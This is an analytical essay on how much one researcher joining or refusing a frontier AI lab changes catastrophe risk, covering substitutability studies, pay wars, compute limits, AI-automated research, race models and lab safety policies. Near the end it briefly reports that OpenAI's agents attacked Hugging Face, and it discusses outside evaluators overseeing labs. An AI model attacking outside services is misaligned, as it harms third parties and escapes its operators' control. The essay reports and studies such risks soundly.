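Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang's *Superstar Extinction* (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while they were still doing research. It compared these stars' co-authors, in 5,267 pairings, with similar co-authors of stars who hadn't died. After a death, the co-authors' output of papers, weighted by how often other researchers cited the journals, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The fall took three or four years to become clear. Output fell by about 12% for co-authors who worked on the most similar topics. It fell no further for those who had worked in the same place as the star than for the rest, and the star's links to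 the main funding agency made no clear difference. The economists inferred that losing the star's ideas reduced the co-authors' output more than losing the star's connections did.

Each star had 47 co-authors on average, so their combined loss was very roughly the output of two to four co-authors. The papers the star would have written were a further loss. A lab that compares a star with the runner-up only on their own work would miss the effect on co-authors.

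A field can make up for the loss of a researcher, even if that researcher's colleagues never do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to the research topics of 452 eminent life scientists after they died. The number of papers by a scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with similar topics whose leading scientists were still alive. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and five years after the death this increase fully offset the fall. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

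These results are good evidence that a field can progress without a particular person, but they come from biology and medicine. A biologist can take up a new topic with a grant and a small laboratory, whereas an outsider can't train a frontier model without enormous computing power. Rival labs have that computing power, so losing a star researcher may delay one lab more than it delays the industry.

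Most people at a lab aren't eminent scientists. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied more ordinary workers in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, using German social security records on about 34,000 unexpected deaths in small firms, which had about 14 employees on average. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years, and matched each firm with a similar one where nobody had died.

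| Years after the death | Extra people hired | Shortfall in staff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.08 | close to zero |

The extra hires add up to only 0.71 of a worker, partly because some of the people who died would have left the firm anyway. Their colleagues also became slightly more likely to stay, and earned about 0.6% more the following year. Jäger and his co-authors estimated from these changes that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The lower figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more because they worked longer hours. Surveys of what firms spend on recruitment and training usually put the cost at about a month's pay.

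Most of these workers had done an apprenticeship, and none of the firms resembled an AI lab, so the exact figures don't apply to labs. The general pattern is still informative. Firms recovered their staff numbers within about three years, but at a considerable cost. This pattern is a better guide to what a lab loses when somebody resigns than when somebody turns down an offer, because a person who never joined takes away no knowledge of how the lab works.

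### Pay and poaching

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Meta's largest packages at $300 million over four years, and Fortune (2025) reported that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cited a reported offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years, or about $62 million a year. Senior AI researchers could expect $3 million to $7 million a year, according to Financial Times figures that TechSpot repeated in July 2025, so the reported offer was worth roughly 9 to 21 times as much.

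A company has no reason to pay one person $62 million if somebody nearly as good would come for $5 million. Meta presumably thought the difference between them was worth most of the extra money, although it may have been wrong. It may also have been paying to learn how a rival worked, to weaken that rival, or to attract other recruits with a famous name.

The rise in pay is also evidence about the elasticities. Meta wanted many more top researchers, and its rivals responded by poaching from Meta and from each other. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI told staff it was "recalibrating" their pay. Its stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold, to $4.4 billion. If many outsiders could have done the work, Meta could have hired them at about the old rate. The supply of top researchers was therefore probably inelastic in the short run, which tends to make each new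 researcher a larger net addition. But labs kept bidding as pay rose, so their demand may have been inelastic too, which tends to make the net addition smaller. Without knowing which was more inelastic, nobody can say whether the net addition was nearer to a tenth of a worker or a whole one.

Some researchers turned Meta down. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD had said they wouldn't match rivals' offers to their staff. They may have thought they could replace anyone who left, or expected most of their staff to stay. Altman claimed that none of OpenAI's top talent had accepted Meta's offers. But after several researchers had left for Meta, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff he felt as if somebody had broken into their home and stolen something.

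Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve future AI systems. Google had just lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Moves like these don't change the number of researchers in the industry, but a researcher may get more done, or do more dangerous work, in one lab than in another.

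### Are top researchers irreplaceable?

The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that good AI researchers could bargain with their employers because they are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are "nearly irreplaceable". The price is plausible for a few people, given what Meta offered. But a high price means that a lab with enough money can hire a substitute, often from a rival. When star scientists died, their colleagues' work suffered lasting damage, which supports the claim that they are hard to replace, but their fields had recovered within about five years. The blog also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, so it was evidently willing to do without them.

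The claim is more convincing when many researchers leave together. According to Astral Codex Ten, labs would find it hard to replace them all at once. Jäger and colleagues estimated that each additional replacement costs a firm more when it is already hiring quickly, so a mass departure would be especially expensive. A lab can poach one specialist fairly easily, but if 30 left in the same week, it would have to outbid every rival for people with the same rare skills.

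Even top researchers may not stay scarce for long. According to the blog, AI systems could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year. Labs would then have a new source of labour that they could easily expand, so a person's refusal to join would make almost no difference to them.

This may not be true of the median engineer. The largest offers went to a small number of people. In the study of 112 stars, Azoulay and colleagues suggested that the deaths of "humdrum" scientists wouldn't have had similarly large effects. An engineer with standard skills is probably one of many strong applicants, and colleagues are less likely to depend on that person's ideas. The lab can also recruit from software companies and banks. This engineer may be only a few per cent better than the runner-up, but can still have a large effect if labs expand when more good people apply. With a demand elasticity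 of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, an engineer exactly as good as the runner-up would add two-thirds of a worker to the industry.

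## How large is one researcher's effect on the risk?

When somebody accepts a lab's offer, the extra work the lab gains affects the risk by changing which developer first builds a dangerous system, how safe that system is, or when it arrives. So even if the lab gains nearly a whole worker, that alone doesn't show how much more likely a catastrophe becomes. A simple model can combine the three effects, but nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

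### A model with made-up numbers

For each developer, take the chance that it is the first to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and multiply this by the chance that a catastrophe follows if it is. The total risk is the sum of the results:

total risk = (*p*₁ × *c*₁) + (*p*₂ × *c*₂) + …

Here *p*₁ is one developer's chance of getting there first, and *c*₁ is the chance that its system then causes a catastrophe. Likewise, *p*₂ and *c*₂ are the chances for the second developer, and so on.

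The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are two labs, each with a 50% chance of being first. The careful lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and the careless lab has a 20% chance. The total risk is 5% plus 10%, or 15%.

A researcher now moves from the careless lab to the careful one. This raises the careful lab's chance of being first by 0.01 percentage points, to 50.01%, and lowers the careless lab's by the same amount. The risk falls by 0.01% of the 10-point difference between the labs, or 1 in 100,000.

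The researcher may also get more done at the new lab, so that the dangerous system arrives sooner and everybody has less time to prepare. Suppose it arrives 0.3 days sooner, and each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Since 0.3 days is a hundredth of a month, the risk rises by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, which cancels the whole gain.

A safety researcher can also change the chance of catastrophe at their lab. If their work cuts that chance at the careful lab from 10% to 9.99%, the total risk falls by about 5 in 100,000, much more than from either of the other effects. But this number is made up too, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

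| Change to the example of the move | Net effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| None | zero |
| The careless lab's risk is 12%, not 20% | up by 0.8 in 100,000 |
| A lost month adds 0.02 points, not 0.1 | down by 0.8 in 100,000 |
| The system arrives a full day sooner | up by 2.3 in 100,000 |
| The researcher gets less done at the new lab, so the system arrives 0.3 days later | down by 2 in 100,000 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. No lab has yet built a system that caused such a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. People disagree about whether a lost month adds to the risk, since some argue that slower research now could lead to a more sudden jump later. The model also treats each lab's risk as fixed, although a careful lab may take less care when a rival is close behind.

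A researcher who does a tenth as much work as another probably changes both the race and the date by about a tenth as much. This smaller effect is still harmful if the other researcher's is, so the question applies to less important researchers too.

### One in 6,000

If 6,000 researchers needed five years to build a dangerous system, adding one more would shorten that time by about 0.3 days, assuming everyone contributed equally.

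The figure of 6,000 is the 2021 count of NeurIPS authors that 80,000 Hours' expert used in arguing that people worried about AI could reasonably do capabilities work for a while. The expert reasoned that companies already had billions of dollars in incentives to do this work, so one more person would hardly speed it up, but that person might learn enough to lead a new area of safety research later. The expert also thought that bringing advanced AI forward slightly now would harm safety much less than being well placed nearer the critical period would help it. The expert didn't mean to excuse labs or large funders. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't rule it out in every case.

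The count of conference authors is a crude measure of the workforce because it includes academics who have never worked on a frontier model and leaves out lab engineers who don't publish. The count is also old, and frontier labs have grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that their total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

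The main problem, which a better count wouldn't fix, is that 1/6,000 is an average share, while the expert's argument depends on a researcher's marginal effect. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and each researcher can run one. The 91st researcher adds an experiment, but the 101st adds none, even though dividing the lab's output equally would still credit that person with about 1% of it.

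Cunningham and colleagues use a rule from economics to convert a researcher's average effect into a marginal one. A lab that wants the most progress for its money shifts spending between researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of progress. Researchers' share of the budget then equals their elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab employs 1% more of them. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, adding 1/6,000 to the number of researchers adds about 1/18,000 to research effort, and the dangerous system arrives 0.1 days sooner instead of 0.3.

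An extra scientist would make more difference in most other fields than in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending across the economy.

The rule can also allow for unequal talent. If a lab pays people in proportion to what they add, someone paid ten times the average salary adds ten times as much as the average researcher. But a lab can misjudge what people add, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shows only what a company believes they add.

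The five-year calculation also assumes that the field stays the same size. Cunningham and colleagues assume for their own estimates that research effort triples each year. At that rate, research effort grows by 1/18,000 in less than half an hour, so one more average researcher would bring later progress forward by that amount of time. A researcher worth 100 average ones would bring it forward by nearly two days. These estimates are only as reliable as the salary share and growth rate used to make them, but they show how much the effect depends on the researcher.

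### Are labs short of people or computing power?

Labs use a great deal of computing power to run experiments that test new ideas. If a shortage of computing power is what limits progress, another researcher may add very little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether labs can use people and computing power in place of each other. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

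In their first model, a 1% rise in relative wages was associated with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This suggests that employees and computing power are good substitutes. If so, a lab with few chips could partly make up for the shortage by hiring people who design experiments more carefully, and an extra researcher would be useful even without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, and that these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. Under this assumption, their estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. A negative number makes no sense in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that research needs people and large experiments in fixed proportions, so adding a researcher without adding an experiment would contribute nothing.

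Whitfill and Wu don't say which model is right, and their data are limited to 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Their staff numbers didn't separate researchers from other employees, and they had to estimate many of the wages. They also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The two estimates may define these categories differently. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing has changed much over time.

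The evidence was still mixed in September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) noted that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but that researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones.

The shortage of computing power affects some researchers more than others. An engineer who makes training more efficient frees computing power for colleagues, while one who needs large experiments leaves less for them. If the supply is fixed, a safety researcher who uses some of it may even slow capabilities work slightly.

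### When AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the work that a new engineer would once have done. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

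Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI or Anthropic, report that Claude was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that OpenAI's figures show how much work it hands to AI agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Both companies chose what to measure and benefit from appearing to be ahead.

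Automation can at first increase how much an additional researcher adds to output. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of review, and a researcher works 1,600 hours a year. Without AI, the researcher finishes 16 projects a year. If AI does all the coding, the researcher can finish 80. The researcher's colleagues also become five times as productive, so nobody's share of the total increases. But if human review is now the only limit on output, employing 1% more reviewers increases output by about 1%, compared with a third of 1% under the earlier estimate.

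Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has started using Claude to review code, which should reduce the need for more human reviewers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process by treating research as many tasks, where doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. In the model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. An extra human is valuable while those tasks limit overall progress, and becomes less valuable as AI takes them over. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it may exaggerate how much a lab would gain by removing the human bottleneck.

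At present, the main human advantage is judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by asking it what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices and judged Mythos Preview's better than the human's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the human could have done better, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

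Safety researchers face the same change. In another Anthropic experiment, two people spent about a week studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 in computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A safety researcher who mainly runs experiments may therefore soon add much less than one who can choose good problems and spot misleading results.

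AI research may also speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Their rough estimate of the recent gain was 9% per point, and even this relied on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported.

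At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI good enough to add about 0.6% to research effort, which improves algorithms by about another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total improvement eventually reaches about two and a half times the original. At 15%, each round is about as large as the one before, so the improvements continue indefinitely. This feedback multiplies everybody's work, so it doesn't necessarily increase one person's effect on the date. But a month lost just before a rapid acceleration could be much more dangerous than a month lost now, because researchers would have little time to study each new system.

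Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI eventually matches the best researchers at today's running costs, one company's existing computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. The frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. One more human researcher would then add almost nothing to the amount of research, but could still affect the risk by deciding what the AI systems work on or noticing that something has gone wrong.

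### Is a tiny chance worth acting on?

About 8 billion people are alive today. If a choice lowers the chance that they all die by 1 in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion multiplied by 1/100,000). Few people could save that many lives in any other job, so even a very small effect on the risk can be a strong reason to take a job or refuse one.

But the researcher in this example would have a 99.999% chance of making no difference. Someone might reasonably prefer to become a doctor and almost certainly help a few hundred people. Philosophers also worry that reasoning from expected values gives too much weight to enormous stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomically large reward. However little you trust the stranger, handing over the wallet looks like a good bet if the promised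 reward is large enough.

If 1,000 researchers each ignored a 1 in 100,000 effect on the risk of extinction, they could together ignore a change of one percentage point. Each would be ignoring it under a rule proposed by the 18th-century naturalist Buffon, who treated any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But people routinely wear seat belts on short journeys where the chance of a serious crash is lower than 1 in 100,000, and the chances in Pascal's mugging are far smaller than that.

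Not knowing whether a researcher's effect would be good or bad is a bigger problem than the small probability of having one. A lottery buyer's odds are tiny, but the buyer knows them and knows that a winning ticket pays out. A researcher may have no idea whether joining a lab would, in expectation, save 80,000 lives or lead to 80,000 deaths. If the two seem equally likely, they cancel out, and the huge stakes don't favor either choice, though they are a strong reason to look for better evidence before choosing.

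### Dividing the credit

Everything so far has used the counterfactual effect. MacAskill, quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, defends this measure on the grounds that it matters whether good gets done, not who does it. But *Shapley values* (2019) objects that it can give paradoxical results when several people are involved. Their counterfactual effects often don't add up to what they achieved together.

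Suppose one engineer knows how to train a model and another knows how to keep the chips running. Together they make a dangerous system arrive 10 days sooner, and neither could speed it up alone. If either had refused, the system would have arrived 10 days later, so each has a counterfactual effect of 10 days. These effects add up to 20 days, even though the system arrived only 10 days sooner.

Now suppose that either engineer could do the whole job alone. With both at work, the system still arrives 10 days sooner, but it would have arrived just as soon with only one of them. Each engineer's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, so neither seems to have caused the speedup.

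Shapley values avoid both results. A person's Shapley value is the amount they add when people join a project one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. When both engineers are needed, the second to join adds all 10 days, and when either would do, the first adds them. Each engineer joins first in half the possible orders, so each averages 5 days in both cases. As *Shapley values an introductory example* points out, the shares always add up to the total, so nobody counts the same achievement twice.

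But an engineer deciding whether to take the job needs to know which case applies, because refusing prevents 10 days of acceleration in the first case and none in the second. The Shapley value is 5 days in both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Using the Shapley value to choose projects can also lead people to duplicate work. Suppose a safety researcher could join a project worth 10 units that a colleague is certain to finish anyway, or start one worth 4 that nobody else will do. Joining the first project looks better because its Shapley value is 5, but it leads to a total of 10 units instead of 14.

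The researcher can fix this by treating the colleague's work as settled, which reduces the value of joining to zero. The method doesn't work if neither has decided yet, because each might assume that the other will do the important project, and then nobody would do it. They would do better to agree on who does what.

The Shapley calculation gives the expert's figure of 1/6,000 if 6,000 interchangeable researchers are the only contributors. The figure would be smaller if investors and chipmakers also got a share. It may be a reasonable way to divide credit or blame, although the philosopher Derek Parfit objected to dividing up a joint result this way. It doesn't predict what would happen if one of the 6,000 did not take part.

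## Does helping the most careful lab reduce the risk?

A researcher who joins the most careful lab makes it slightly more likely that this lab, rather than a careless one, builds the first dangerous system. The calculation in the previous section treated each lab's care as fixed, but a strong, careful lab may lead its rivals to copy its precautions, or to drop their own to keep up. Most of the argument is about Anthropic, because its founders left OpenAI to run a more careful company and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead.

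### The case for a careful leader

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on the choices of the people who build AI, and aren't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company could therefore lower the risk from its own models and from other companies' models, compared with a world without that company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and they have to match responsible practices if those practices attract the best staff. Detailed public reports about risk also help society to oversee the industry.

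When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a researcher can influence a lab without working there. But he gives no figures, and only people with offers from rivals can do this. The blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates name whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

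Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Yet he makes a similar argument in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which says that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Carlsmith thinks the only viable reason for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is that somebody else may build it anyway. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for making it safe.

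He prefers a world with Anthropic in it because a leading company can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models, publish its alignment research, show what good practice looks like, and support regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. He also points out that the comparison has a weakness, because it depends on assumptions about what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. If they would be at OpenAI making it more careful, one drawback of Anthropic's existence is that they aren't there.

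A leading lab can also warn the public with some authority, because it has seen models that outsiders haven't. For this reason, Carlsmith wants Anthropic to choose its warnings wisely. But a lab's commercial success gives people grounds to dismiss its warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House, accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of spreading fear to get regulation that suited the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

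### The case against

Amodei thinks a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, but he concedes the main objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still raise standards from second place.

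Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, makes a similar charge. He joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he still describes the company as sincere and its staff as altruistic. But he worries that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety.

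By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then decided to stay near the frontier without making it advance faster. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh thinks the company has accelerated the race considerably by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to pursue the same goal. He thinks it has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

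Zarkesh also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. If OpenAI is nearly as careful as Anthropic, Anthropic has much less excuse for racing it. Its staff would then have to consider that work they are proud of may have done harm, a possibility Zarkesh found deeply unsettling when he considered it himself. He believes that Anthropic's hostility towards OpenAI and China has held back cooperation with both.

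Zarkesh is a good source on how people inside Anthropic reason, but he is less well placed to know how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and he doesn't offer an estimate. He doesn't want Anthropic to close. He praises its research and its work on regulation, and thinks it could do a great deal of good if it learned to trust its competitors.

His argument about incentives applies to other labs too. Suppose three labs each believe that the other two are twice as dangerous as their own. Each has a reason to hire and build quickly, although at most one of them can be right. Something like this has already happened twice, when people who were worried about a race added another competitor to it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because its founders didn't trust Google to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's founders later stopped trusting OpenAI.

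Other people may also take a careful lab's participation as permission to build AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, argued that if a company as worried as Anthropic is building AI, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it.

### How a race wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), is the best-known mathematical model of this problem. Its rules are simple:

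1. Each of *n* teams has some level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety.
3. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everybody.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

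The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is low, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skimping.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake whenever *es* is greater than *Δ*. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can double its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

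If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, every team chooses the same level of safety. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* per unit given up, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But disaster also becomes more likely if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *es*/*μ* equals 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. In a third version, each team knows only its own skill, *c*, and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), again up to a maximum of 1.

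These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The most skilled team wins in every case. Racing doesn't change who wins, but it makes the winner less careful.

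More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in most conditions so does adding more teams. But if each team knows only its own skill and enmity is very low, a third team can make disaster slightly less likely, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two and can take more precautions without falling behind.

The paper's surprising conclusion is that knowledge increases the risk. In the table, this is clearest when teams learn their own skill. Learning other teams' skill can raise or lower the risk, because a leader takes less care when it sees a close rival and more when it sees a long lead.

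These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams can't make agreements or copy each other's precautions. RLHF is a counterexample to the assumption about speed, since it was both a safety technique and a commercial success. Most importantly, the results assume that all teams dislike disaster equally, so none is more careful by nature. In the version where every team knows the others' skill, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

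In this model, whether a new researcher raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the lab they join is ahead, not on which lab calls itself the careful one. With enmity of 0.5, a hire that raises the leader's skill by 0.01 lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points, while the same hire at the second-placed lab raises it by two points.

Enmity in the model measures how much a team would mind a rival's *safe* victory, so it also differs from the distrust that Zarkesh describes. Fear that an authoritarian government would use safe AI to oppress people counts as enmity, but fear that OpenAI would lose control of its AI doesn't. The two fears are easy to confuse in practice, and both give a lab a reason to hurry.

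*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models teams that differ in how careful they are and divide their spending between safety and performance. An outsider can subsidise one of the teams. When one team was much more safety-conscious than its competitors, subsidising that team was usually better for society than subsidising a competitor. When it was only somewhat more safety-conscious, subsidising it was often worse than subsidising a competitor.

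An able recruit helps a lab much as a subsidy would, so a researcher needs to know how much more careful the most careful lab is than its rivals. In the model, if the difference is small, helping a rival is often the better choice.

Timing may also matter. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled an AI race in *To Regulate or Not* and found that when victory was close, teams that ignored safety were bound to win, which left society worse off. When victory was far off, society did better under some conditions if teams took more risks. If advanced AI is now near, a strong new competitor may do more harm than it would have ten years ago.

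### How the careful lab has behaved

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They said they wanted to build a company around safety from the start, but also believed they had to build advanced models to lead on safety.

A Chinese retelling of an investigation by *The Atlantic* (龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*) describes years of growing distrust before the split. In 2017 two of OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money by having governments bid for rights to its future technology. Amodei objected that this would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told the magazine that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such technology to any country.

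Amodei also fought to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that required the company to stop competing with any safer project that appeared and help it. In the race model, following the clause would have removed a team and made enmity between the remaining teams matter less. The split instead produced two teams whose leaders, by this account, still despise each other.

The best early evidence for the Race to the Top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released safety policies after Anthropic released its own in 2023. But governments were asking companies for such policies at the same time, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example mattered.

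Anthropic weakened its own policy in February 2026. Zarkesh says it removed a commitment to pause capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. An Axios passage reproduced by the blog armageddonprose, in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, quotes the new version, which promises to delay dangerous work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's care would then depend on its lead, much as the leading team's care does in the race model when teams know each other's skill. A longer lead would let Anthropic keep its promise, which supporters could call a reason to strengthen the company. But Amodei says the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

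In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

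Anthropic had largely kept its promise by mid-October. It gave six people from METR office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR estimated that Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The evaluators believed that help from AI accounted for much of the increase.

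OpenAI delivered less. On 16 November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but said it didn't meet Altman's commitment. He later concluded that neither lab was giving evaluators everything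 that "employee-like access" implies.

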